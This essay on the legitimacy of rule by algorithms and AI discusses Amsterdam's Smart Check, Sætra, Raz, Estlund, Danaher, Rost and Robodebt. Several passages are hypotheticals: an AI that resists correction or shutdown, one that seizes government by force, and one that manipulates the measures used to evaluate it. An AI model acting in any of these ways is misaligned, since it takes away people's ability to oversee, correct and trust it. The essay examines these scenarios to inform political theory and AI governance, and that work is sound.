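In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. By the journalists' account, it met none of the three promises. It flagged more people than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a flag. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants did worse than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have reduced the number of flags, but finds the new bias harder to explain.

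A project summary on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers assessed the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says they did not. If so, nobody could directly compare the two during the pilot, and both verdicts on the model's performance are less certain than they sound.

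An analysis can show a bias of 22 per cent and still be inconclusive. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, the same 22 per cent difference would be considerably stronger evidence of bias.

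In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because he could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted another year to improve it. The city council agreed to end the project the following April, by which time it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Criticism by the city's own standard had worked, but the city had made this much easier by writing the standard down, testing for it, giving its code to journalists, and putting people in charge who were willing to stop.

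It then went back to the caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point, since a system's failure in a test does not show that the alternative is any better.

The city's Participation Council, up to 15 people who represented benefit recipients, had objected long before the pilot. Officials presented the plan to it in late 2021, and in March 2022 it advised them to stop. Some of its complaints were about bias, such as the use of applicants' year of birth, and officials removed age and other variables in response. But the council also thought that profiling applicants to catch a small number of irregularities was disproportionate and violated their fundamental rights, and it worried about the lack of democratic control. Officials could not have resolved these objections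 by removing variables or running an unbiased pilot.

The council said only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check screened for errors as well as fraud, so this figure understates what it might have found. Caseworkers already read every application, so the complaint has to be about statistical profiling, not checking as such. De Koning attributed the council's resistance to emotion and the fear of another scandal. That may explain why its members felt strongly, but it does not show that their argument about proportion was wrong.

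Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. He opposed Smart Check, but in asking this question he accepted both the technology and the city's professed wish to help its residents, and challenged only the decision about what to look for.

### Walzer and Jaeggi

The Participation Council appealed to rights that Amsterdam already recognised. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer thought that most good social criticism works like this. His *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987) distinguishes three ways of arriving at moral standards: discovering them, inventing them, or interpreting the ones a community already lives by. He preferred interpretation, and thought that the best critics usually belonged to the society they criticised. Rulers unintentionally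 help such critics by claiming to serve everybody, since they can hardly say that they govern for their own benefit. Their subjects can then use that claim against them.

Walzer's earlier book *Spheres of Justice* (1983) argues that the goods a society distributes have shared meanings, which determine who should get them. If people understand medical care as something for the sick, it should go to those who need it, not to those who can pay. Injustice arises when one good, such as money, determines who gets all the others. Performance could come to play the same role. A hospital that gives beds to the patients who will most improve its statistics violates its own community's understanding of what hospital beds are for.

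This approach depends on people sharing the meanings it appeals to. Walzer accepted that an unequal distribution could be just in a caste society whose members truly shared its beliefs, which many readers found hard to accept. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that people argue about justice where they disagree about what their practices mean. In Amsterdam, for example, officials understood fairness as an equal share of wrongful investigations, while the Participation Council thought it unfair to profile applicants at all. Walzer can reply that each side must show that its interpretation makes better sense of the community's other laws and habits. That gives them something to argue about, but it may not settle the dispute.

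In *Critique of Forms of Life*, first published in German in 2014, the German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi distinguishes internal criticism from immanent criticism. Internal criticism holds people to norms they already accept, which she thinks is too conservative because it aims only to bring practice back into line with those norms. Immanent criticism looks for norms that a practice cannot do without and shows that the practice undermines them. The model is Karl Marx's account of the labour market, which depends on workers being free and equal parties to a contract but leaves them little choice but to accept the terms on offer. Removing this contradiction would require changing both the market and the idea of freedom it relies on, not just enforcing contracts better.

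Welfare checks may contain a contradiction of this sort. The office depends on applicants to tell the truth about their lives, but if it treats them as suspects, they have a reason to say as little as possible. Marc van Hoof, a lawyer who represents welfare recipients, told the journalists that the government and the people do not trust each other. In the article published by the Pulitzer Center, the city itself said that the national system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". If so, a more accurate algorithm would not solve the main problem.

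Jaeggi judges ways of life by how well they solve their problems and learn from them. But people can disagree about whether a problem exists. An official may accept some distrust as necessary to protect public money. An immanent critic therefore needs evidence that the way the practice works causes the harm, such as evidence that honest applicants withhold information where checks are harsher.

### Lyotard against Habermas on agreement

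When people disagree about a standard, Habermas would have them reason it out. He holds that a norm is right if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion where only the better argument counted. Amsterdam's consultation fell short of this. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved of Smart Check, but the representatives of the people it would assess did not, and the city went ahead.

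Lyotard replied to Habermas that consensus "has become an outmoded and suspect value." He thought Habermas was wrong to suppose that everybody could agree on rules for every language game, since describing, commanding and promising follow such different rules. He also rejected Habermas's assumption that discussion aims at agreement. In science, Lyotard said, agreement is a passing stage, and somebody always disturbs it by changing the rules. He called this paralogy and distinguished it from innovation, which a system uses to become more efficient, though he admitted that one often turns into the other.

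The proposal to drop age from Smart Check's list of variables was an innovation in this sense, since it improved the model by the city's own measure. The council's advice to stop came closer to paralogy, because it replaced the question of whether the model spread its errors evenly with the question of whether the city should profile applicants at all. De Zwart's question about unclaimed benefits could count as either. It changes what the city looks for, but an efficient welfare department might adopt it without reconsidering anything else.

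Lyotard's warning about consensus is useful wherever officials treat the end of a consultation as proof of agreement. He also saw that institutions tend to ignore the boldest moves, and noted that scientists have had to wait decades for a hearing because their work upset too many accepted positions at once. But he said that a request to change the rules of science is justified only by the new ideas it generates, and novelty is a poor guide in politics, where a benefits office that invents a new way to suspect people has also changed the rules. Lyotard knew he needed more than novelty, and called for an idea of justice that did not depend on consensus. He began to supply one by ruling out terror, the threat of exclusion from the game. That looks very much like a rule for every language game, although he had argued against Habermas that nobody could find such a rule.

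Lyotard and Habermas are closer in practice than they sound. Lyotard allowed agreements as long as they were local and the parties could cancel them. Habermas did not think an actual agreement was enough to make a norm right, because people may have agreed out of fear or ignorance. Lyotard insisted that someone who wants to change a rule has to be able to speak before anybody can consider her reasons. But she will usually want to persuade the others, and then she needs reasons they could accept.

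### A society with no other standards

Criticising a system by its own standards is hardest in a society whose systems achieve every stated purpose and whose members have given up every other standard. The nurses arrive within a day, the wounds heal, and nobody minds that the service reads private messages. Every target is met and still serves its purpose, so Jaeggi's critic finds no contradiction, and Walzer's has no other commitments to interpret. Objecting that the system may have shaped its members' preferences assumes that people should form their own, a standard these people have also given up.

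It is doubtful that a society could get this far. Its members must know whether their systems are achieving their purposes, so they cannot stop caring whether the figures are true. This gives them a reason to protect a nurse who reports that wounds are not healing, though only as long as her reports help the service to perform. Stated purposes also leave many questions open. "Health", for example, does not settle whether a nurse should prolong a painful life by a month. Someone has to decide such cases, others may disagree, and they will have to argue from considerations that nobody had written down, like the limit on salt in Dantzig's diet.

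If a society did get this far, criticism from within would fail, but the society could still be criticised. A society in which everyone accepted slavery, including the slaves, would still be doing wrong, and an outsider could say so. Walzer himself allowed for a minimal code, common to all societies, that forbids things such as murder and gross cruelty. A member could also object, as Lyotard hoped, by proposing a standard that nobody there had held before. She could not show the others that they were already committed to it, and they might not listen.

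A defender of performance can fairly ask what a critic would be complaining about if every purpose is achieved and everyone is content. The answer depends on how people came to have no further purposes to state. If a member began to care about privacy, in one such society she could say so and the others would have to take it into account, while in another she would have nobody to tell. Until then, the two societies could have exactly the same performance record.

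## Whether good results can make rule by systems legitimate

A defender of performance can admit that those two societies differ and still ask why the difference matters if everyone in both is healthy and content. On this view, a system earns the right to rule by ruling well. The Norwegian political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra has developed this argument for rule by AI.

### The magical decision box

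Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, imagines that a society discovers a box of unknown origin, and asks whether the society should use it. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that these policies achieve the goals far better than those of human experts, and nobody has found a major error. However, nobody can work out how the box reasons.

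Sætra argues from three premises that AI should make policy in certain areas of science, engineering and economics. First, politics must establish a society's fundamental values, and people should judge policies by them. Second, society should adopt the policies that do best by those values. Third, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in those areas. Sætra says that his paper is "null and void" until the third premise comes true. As an early sign that it might, he cites the AI Economist, a program whose tax policies raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulated economy.

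Sætra calls the defence shallow because it must still withstand five objections. One is that people need politics to live well, as Aristotle seems to have thought. He replies that most citizens already take little part in politics, and that on another reading Aristotle ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's.

A second objection is that people will not see a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. Sætra answers that citizens would still debate society's values, and that more of them could join in once the technical detail was gone. They would all be equally excluded from working out the policies. He also points to WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design an algorithm for delivering donated food. The deliveries became more efficient and people thought the results fairer.

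Others object that machines have no morality and so should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra says that, taken literally, this would rule out brake assist in cars. He adds that a machine incapable of morality is also incapable of corruption.

He responds to the complaint that nobody can follow the system's reasoning by arguing that politicians cannot follow all their economists' reasoning either, and mainly need to know what a tax reform will do. Advisers would be of little use if they never went beyond what politicians could work out for themselves. To make someone answerable for bad decisions, he suggests a human council to supervise the machines, or legal liability for the companies that make them.

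Sætra attaches conditions. People must set the fundamental goals democratically, monitor the system for bias and side effects, be able to step in during a crisis, and keep a backup in case the system fails or they want to use it less. He recalls that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many models trained on normal behaviour. He also accepts that real AI differs from the box because companies build it, often for profit, so it needs closer supervision.

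These conditions make the defence more plausible, but they also change what it defends. If citizens choose the goals and can take the power back, the system's right to rule comes at least partly from their authorisation, and its good results are their reason for giving it. Testing whether results are enough by themselves requires removing these conditions. Suppose the box takes over the government by force and then governs just as well. Sætra's replies about participation and accountability no longer apply, so only the results could justify its rule.

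Policies also contain choices about values, as did the program that scheduled buses by minutes of delay. An AI system that adjusted traffic lights and speed limits, one of Sætra's examples, would need a figure for how many hours of delay are worth one life. To answer all such questions in advance, citizens would have to foresee thousands of them.

An AI system may also have its own values. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment that asked four language models whether to sacrifice one person to save five. In two of the three versions, Claude was very reluctant to do so and the other models were not. The researchers then told the models to reason from duties, from consequences, or from a balance of the two. Gemini's answers changed with these instructions, while Llama's hardly did. Newer models may behave differently, but a society that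 sets an AI system's goals still has to check that the system is pursuing them.

Sætra has since sounded more cautious. In Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he says that every society mixes technocracy with democracy, but that "we should be wary of trying to go all out".

### Authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a deeper reason to obey a capable system. He treats authority as a service to the people who obey it. An authority is normally justified over someone if she will act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by judging for herself. Drivers already have reason to avoid collisions and get home, and they do both better by obeying traffic lights than by deciding for themselves at every junction.

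Raz thought that a directive should replace a person's own judgement rather than be weighed alongside it. Suppose a driver who decides for herself whether to cross is right 95 times in 100, and the lights are right 99 times. If she obeys the lights only when she agrees with them, she is still deciding for herself and will be right 95 times. To do better, she has to obey them even when she thinks they are wrong. Raz allowed exceptions for obvious mistakes, such as lights stuck on red.

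This account suits AI well, because the driver can defer to the lights without knowing how they work, as long as she has good evidence that they do better than she does. But Raz's test applies person by person and subject by subject. An expert on medicines may have no reason to defer to the government about which drugs are safe, although her neighbours do. Raz also thought that in some matters, such as choosing a husband, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. A society might reasonably say the same about choosing its basic goals.

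Raz's test compares the authority with the judgement people would otherwise rely on, which in government is usually that of officials. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, complain that sceptics tend to blame technology for evils that exist in most large organisations. They add that refusing to use machine learning can have serious drawbacks. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, were biased too. Engel observes that the human brain is at least as opaque as a language model, but that people have had thousands of years of practice dealing with one another.

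AI does not have to be perfect to improve on human caseworkers, but that comparison is less helpful in deciding how much power to give it. A biased caseworker affects only her own cases, whereas a biased program can affect every case in the city. But auditors can run a program on 10,000 old files and correct it once for everybody, which they cannot do with a caseworker.

### Knowing better and being in charge

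The political philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a government should do. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he denies that this makes them anyone's boss and calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy". Dantzig's doctor knew that 200 bouillon cubes were too many for one day, but this gave him no right to control what Dantzig ate.

Estlund is answering an argument for rule by the knowledgeable, or epistocracy, which Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out in steps:

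1. There are standards for judging public decisions that do not depend on how anyone made them.
2. Some people are better than others at finding out which decisions meet these standards.
3. If so, giving those people most or all of the power makes the decisions more likely to be legitimate.
4. So decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people hold the power.

Estlund accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. He thinks a government may coerce people only if every reasonable person could accept its justification for doing so. Reasonable people can reject rule by the educated, for instance, because the educated may share biases that nobody has identified yet.

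This suspicion has less force against Sætra's box, which belongs to no social class. Sætra concludes that if people had not made the box, no particular group would have reason to object to its rule. But a citizen can believe that the box favours nobody and still ask why its answers should bind her. Sætra's best reply is that citizens authorised it, and that reply depends on more than results.

Raz's account may seem to commit Estlund's fallacy. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects to Raz with the example of someone saving for retirement who might do best by treating a financial expert's advice as binding. She would be foolish to ignore the advice, but she would not be disobeying anyone with a right to her obedience. Defenders of Raz can reply that a government also has to coordinate people, and that traffic lights would be useless if every driver followed a different expert.

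That is a good reason to have one authority for each junction, but several candidates could usually do the job. Suppose a company's program would prevent one more accident a year than the council's. That would not give the company the right to take over the junctions. If its program would prevent a thousand accidents, the council would have a duty to hire the company or copy its methods, and residents could rightly be furious if it refused. Good results can create strong duties for people who already hold authority without giving that authority to whoever achieves the results.

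### Danaher on opacity

Danaher models his argument on Estlund's. He concentrates on systems whose reasoning people cannot follow, and sets aside the worry that companies and governments collect data in secret. He argues that legitimate public decisions require a procedure that people can take part in and understand, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both participation and understanding.

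Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where a program puts each item on whatever shelf has room. The system is efficient, but very different products end up side by side. Workers know what the system is for, but they cannot find anything unless the program plans their route. Danaher fears that public institutions could gradually reach the same position by adopting programs that are easy to follow at first and become more complicated later.

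He thinks people need to know more than a system's general purpose. If a program selects a taxpayer for an audit, she should be able to examine the factors behind the choice, because a government that coerces her without allowing this does not respect her as an equal. But developers and governments keep many programs secret, and machine learning produces rules that nobody wrote. Programmers also build new programs on top of old ones, until no single person understands the whole.

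Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure. He says that a court judged only by its results could treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate, and that if only procedure mattered, a respectful process could be legitimate even when it clearly led to a bad decision. He concedes that algorithms predict better than experts in some fields, could help understaffed tax offices, and might treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials do. He therefore does not want simply to dismantle algorithmic systems, though he doubts that any single way of keeping people involved would be enough.

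People can understand why a system's answer is right without knowing how the system found it. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why an answer is right does more for fairness, trust and the ability to challenge decisions than access to an algorithm's inner workings.

Dantzig's problem of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs at the lowest cost is a good example. Let the computer print a number uᵢ for each man and vⱼ for each job, such that

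uᵢ + vⱼ ≤ cᵢⱼ for every man i and job j.

Every assignment uses each man and each job once, so none can cost less than Σuᵢ + Σvⱼ. If the computer's assignment costs exactly that much, it must be the cheapest. Mathematicians have proved that uᵢ and vⱼ can always be chosen so that the cheapest assignment costs exactly this sum. A clerk can therefore check the answer with 4,900 comparisons and some addition, without knowing how the computer found it or looking at any other assignment.

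The proof does not show whether cost should decide who gets which job, and most public decisions have no such proof. Nobody can check by arithmetic whether a prisoner would have reoffended if a judge had released him. Danaher's objection is therefore strongest where a system predicts what individuals will do.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025), a paper from the London School of Economics, rejects his approach altogether. It argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. A minister who hides her reasons, for instance, may be withholding an explanation she owes citizens. But algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so standards of legitimacy made for human rulers apply to them with less force. Volkov concludes that opponents of rule by algorithms need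 new arguments, not that such rule is legitimate.

Volkov is right that the charge of opacity needs a further reason. But if a minister owes citizens an explanation, she cannot escape that duty by handing the decision to a program, any more than by tossing a coin. As long as people install a system and enforce its decisions, the old standards apply to them. Volkov's doubt matters most for a system that nobody can overrule. One of the new arguments against such a system may be that no ruler owes the public anything.

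### Rost's six tests

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a system far more capable than any human institution, under favourable assumptions. A constitution limits the system to a particular task, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and must renew its mandate periodically, and the system is at least trying to do its job. Rost tries out six tests on existing institutions, then applies them to this superintelligent authority. The proposal would be inadequate if it failed any one of them.

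| Test | Existing case | Problem under superintelligence | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can citizens assess its reasons? | An algorithm used in criminal sentencing | Its reasoning is beyond them | New political theory |
| Accountability: can others question and punish it? | Central banks | Overseers cannot judge its work | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | It may be able to resist | Technical progress, perhaps |
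| Non-domination: do people control its power to interfere? | The European Commission | It could interfere at will, even if it never does | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it do only what lower levels cannot? | National parliaments' checks on EU law | Its success attracts more and more tasks | Better institutions |
| Resilience: can society cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

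Rost counts the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience as structural, meaning they would persist however engineers built the system. The other two failures depend on technical problems that researchers might solve.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but required warnings about its limitations and did not let it determine the sentence. In effect, the court allowed the program to provide expert advice but gave it no authority over judges. The developer kept the program's workings secret, but people could have understood them if they had been published. If a superintelligence reasoned in ways that no human could follow, publishing its workings would not help, and a judge might be unable to assess its advice independently.

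Legislators can see whether a central bank meets its inflation target, question its governor and appoint a new one. These checks still work if the bank is secretive. But under a superintelligent authority, every check depends on overseers being able to judge the authority's performance, so if they cannot, all the checks fail at once.

Rost calls the argument from good results the strongest case for AI government, and Raz's account the most promising path to legitimacy. Both require that people can judge the results for themselves. A superintelligence might anticipate and influence the measures they use. It might also be the only one able to tell whether a measure still captures what people value. The defence would then be circular, because people would need good measures to evaluate the ruler, and would need the ruler's abilities to tell whether those measures are good.

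People can sometimes break this circle without matching the ruler's abilities. For example, passengers can tell whether a bus came. This is harder when results take decades or when the result is that something did not happen, such as a war that only the treaty monitor had predicted. Rost therefore suggests limiting such an authority to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

Rost's tests come largely from democratic and republican theory, so one might suspect that a superintelligence was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. That is a fair answer to the objection that nothing could pass, but someone who follows Raz can still deny that citizens need to understand a ruler's reasoning. The need for independent evaluation is much harder to deny, because without it nobody could know that the results were good.

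### Whether bad results can refute a ruler

Defenders of rule by results can argue that this justification leaves a government more open to criticism than others do. A government that claims obedience because it keeps people fed loses its justification when they starve, whereas a king who rules by divine right can still claim during a famine that God appointed him.

How far results can test this claim depends on who reports them. Suppose a citizen thinks it equally likely that a policy worked or failed. An agency always announces success if the policy worked, and announces success with probability *f* if it failed. Once the agency has announced success, the probability that the policy worked is

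0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5*f*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *f*).

If a citizen starts out 50 per cent confident that a system has succeeded, an announcement of success from independent inspectors should make her 91 per cent confident, provided they report every success correctly and mistake one failure in ten for a success. If the announcement comes from the ruler's own office, which would report nine failures in ten as successes, she should be only 53 per cent confident. If the office would report every failure as a success, its announcement should leave her confidence at 50 per cent.

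Accurate figures do not solve the problem if the ruler chooses the measure after seeing them. Suppose a government publishes ten unrelated indicators, each as likely to rise as to fall whatever the government does, and then asks people to judge it by one that rose. The probability that at least one will rise is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9 per cent. Fixing the measure in advance prevents this trick, but a ruler who fixes it alone can pick something it already does well. Nor can the ruler claim that the choice is scientific, because, as Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, no established science determines what a society should optimise. Bad results can therefore reliably refute a ruler's claim only if someone else has a say in choosing the measure and can collect the evidence.

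Governments that do not face competitive elections provide a real test of whether good results can make rule legitimate. Political scientists use the term "performance legitimacy" when such a government seeks support based on economic growth, order or public services. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao argued that this basis is unstable in China, because it commits the government to concrete promises that people can see it break. In *The Third Wave* (1991), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that success can also be dangerous, because a regime that has achieved its purpose may no longer seem necessary. Both arguments support the defenders' view that results can undermine a ruler.

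Rulers who justify their power by results have a reason to exaggerate them. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth figures with the amount of light that satellites record at night. He could detect exaggeration this way because the governments did not control the satellites. For the same increase in light, more authoritarian governments reported more growth. His results suggest that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35 per cent, so true growth of 4 per cent could be reported as 5.4 per cent. The overstatement was larger where governments had a stronger incentive to exaggerate.

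False reports can also deceive the ruler. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials under pressure to report success greatly exaggerated their harvests. Amartya Sen notes that as the famine approached its peak, the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. Starving people could tell without statistics that the policy had failed, but they could not publish what they knew or vote the government out. The Communist Party stayed in power after tens of millions of deaths.

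Governments can also misjudge their own support. When the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick asked people in China directly whether they supported the Communist Party, more than 90 per cent said they did. The researchers also gave respondents lists of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Only some lists included a statement about the party, so comparing the averages gave an estimate of support without revealing anyone's answer. This method put support at between 50 and 70 per cent. A majority may still have been sincere, but the direct question could not show how large it was.

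Democratic governments also manage impressions. Engel describes this as a classic task of government and says that AI could help by tailoring the message to each person. Engel adds that perceived legitimacy does not track performance closely anyway, because people may not notice good government or may not hear about bad government. In a democracy, however, an opposition party has a reason to find failures and is usually free to publicise them. A ruler that ran the public services, compiled the statistics and personalised the news would remove most of the ways bad results could count against it.

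### What people accept

Several experiments have tested whether people accept decisions by AI when they expect good results. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of how the government handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. In some descriptions people did the work, and in others AI did it with clear benefits. A third set described the same benefits but also warned of one of three risks: that the government would come to depend on AI, that people could not fully challenge the AI's decisions, or that its workings were obscure.

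Describing only the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 (0.36 standard deviations), but it also increased people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale (0.25 standard deviations). When the description included a warning, trust fell below its level for human officials. The sense of losing control rose from 4.14 under human officials to between 5.36 and 5.43 (0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations), and about two-thirds of respondents wanted the state to use less AI.

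Good results do increase acceptance, but people also care about other things. This counts against Sætra's hope that AI could make government more efficient and leave the rest of political life unchanged. However, the experiment does not show that people mind unchallengeable AI more than unchallengeable officials, because the descriptions of human officials included no matching warnings, even though many benefit claimants have found officials hard to challenge.

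Acceptance also depends on how much of the decision AI makes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports a 2020 German experiment in which people consistently regarded decisions by AI alone as illegitimate but were more favourable when AI supported human decision-makers. *From institutional trust to AI adoption*, a study of public services in China, concludes from earlier work that support for automating sensitive tasks depends on whether the task seems suitable and whether people can see that someone is supervising.

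People sometimes accept decisions that go against them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested a system in which an AI interviewer collected people's experiences of policy issues and a display showed these alongside predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 participants, all of whom saw decisions they had opposed, the display increased trust and perceived legitimacy. The sample was small, and the AI helped people understand one another's views, so the result is little evidence of whether they would accept AI as a ruler.

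An experiment by Engel and two colleagues gives more support to the view that good results can make rule legitimate. Participants, most of them students, earned money by doing a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay extra to influence which organisations received the money. The more influence an arrangement offered, the more they would pay for it, and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most of them correctly expected that other people would also choose organisations they approved of. Engel concludes that they wanted influence mainly to get the outcome they preferred. Yet their willingness to pay for influence is some evidence that they did not expect to get that outcome without it.

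When people accept an AI system's decision, they may simply agree with it. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* reports three experiments in which people's reactions depended about as much on whether the AI's verdict fitted their moral and political values as on their general attitude to AI. A right to rule requires more than agreement because, as Scharpf says, it must give people a duty to obey decisions they dislike.

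The level of acceptance also cannot settle whether a government has the right to rule. In the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, trust rose among respondents who read only about the benefits and fell among those who read an added paragraph about the faults. If trust gave governments the right to rule, a government could gain that right by leaving that paragraph out. Acceptance is better evidence when people know a system's faults, have heard its critics and could reject it without penalty.

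## Who answers for a system's decisions

People can weigh a system's faults only if those who run it must disclose them to someone. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens describes this accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor supplies information, the forum debates and judges it, and the actor may face consequences.

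According to Bovens, an actor is held to account, rather than merely supplying information, only if it could face consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them. These consequences include fines, a minister's resignation, and an embarrassing appearance on television. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Publishing data is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Consulting people in advance is not enough either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise officials to stop Smart Check, but that did not make the officials accountable to the council.

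A forum often struggles to find the right actor. Policies pass through many committees and desks, and the people who shaped them may have left before anything goes wrong. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and describes organisations as governed by "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Automation adds more hands. Suppose a parliament votes to reduce errors in disability benefits, an agency buys a model from a supplier, and an official sends out the refusals that the model recommends. Accountability can fail at every stage:

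| Who | Information | Debate | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Hears about the savings but not the method | Refers questions to the agency | Faces voters years later, over many other issues |
| Agency | Cannot inspect the supplier's model | Replies that it followed the purchasing rules | Pays compensation out of public money |
| Supplier | Calls the model a trade secret | Answers to the agency, not to claimants | Loses a contract at worst |
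| Model | Produces a score without a reason | Cannot defend the policy behind the score | Has no post or reputation to lose |
| Official | Sees only the score | Can say only that the system advised refusal | Risks more by overruling the score than by following it |

A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, or the person at the top, or any member, or each person according to what they did. Bovens thinks the last option is the fairest way to assign blame, but the forum must then find out who did what. Switching off the model may protect later claimants without anyone having explained why an earlier claim was refused.

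### The arithmetic of Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme went wrong without any advanced technology, since its central calculation was a division. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview.

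Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight. The tax office knew what employers had paid her, but often only as a total for the year. The program spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given and compared this average with what she had declared. If she did not explain the difference, the program treated the average as her actual income for each fortnight.

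Take someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13. She truthfully declares no income while on benefit. If her employer reported only the financial year, the program assigns her

(13 × 2,000 + 13 × 0) ÷ 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| On benefit | No | Yes | |
| Real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 in total |
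| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 in total |

She now appears to have hidden A$13,000. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight. Although she owes nothing, the program would then calculate a debt of 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$5,525, and the scheme's 10 per cent penalty would raise it to about A$6,078.

The program wrongly uses her annual total as evidence of when she earned the money. The total itself is correct, so checking the program's data against the tax records would not reveal the error. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but she claimed no benefit then, so nothing offsets the false debt.

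Income averaging does no harm to a person whose pay never changes, but many people on benefits have pay that varies, as an expert who advised the Royal Commission explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Students are especially likely to lose out because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

### Savings and proof

The government that approved Robodebt had made controlling the budget one of its main promises. It expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching income records. Holmes wrote that public servants went to remarkable lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings".

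The department had matched tax and benefit records before, but had used a discrepancy only as a reason to look further. Each year it chose about 20,000 files that seemed most likely to contain a large overpayment. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details. The Robodebt proposal included 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, about 14 times as many per year. It could produce the promised savings only if most reviews were done without an officer.

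The forecasters seem to have assumed that discrepancies meant debts. They also ignored the likelihood that officers had already recovered most of the money from the worst files. The total recovered included payments on false debts, so the program's most likely error improved its measured performance.

Robodebt also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Officers had previously used legal powers to obtain evidence of a debt, but now recipients had to disprove the average, sometimes for wages they had earned five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had closed. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people reply online.

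In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. The program still used averages when people did not reply. Failure to reply was poor evidence of debt, since someone who has moved house will miss a letter whether or not she owes anything. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

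### What the watchdogs knew

The Social Security Act required officials to use actual fortnightly income, which gave them a ground for objecting to the scheme. If performance had been the only standard, they would have had none, because the scheme promised to save so much. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the Act. A minute to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would have to change. By early March the proposal for cabinet said that it would not, and did not mention averaging. A few officials had kept the legal problem from the people who most needed to know about it.

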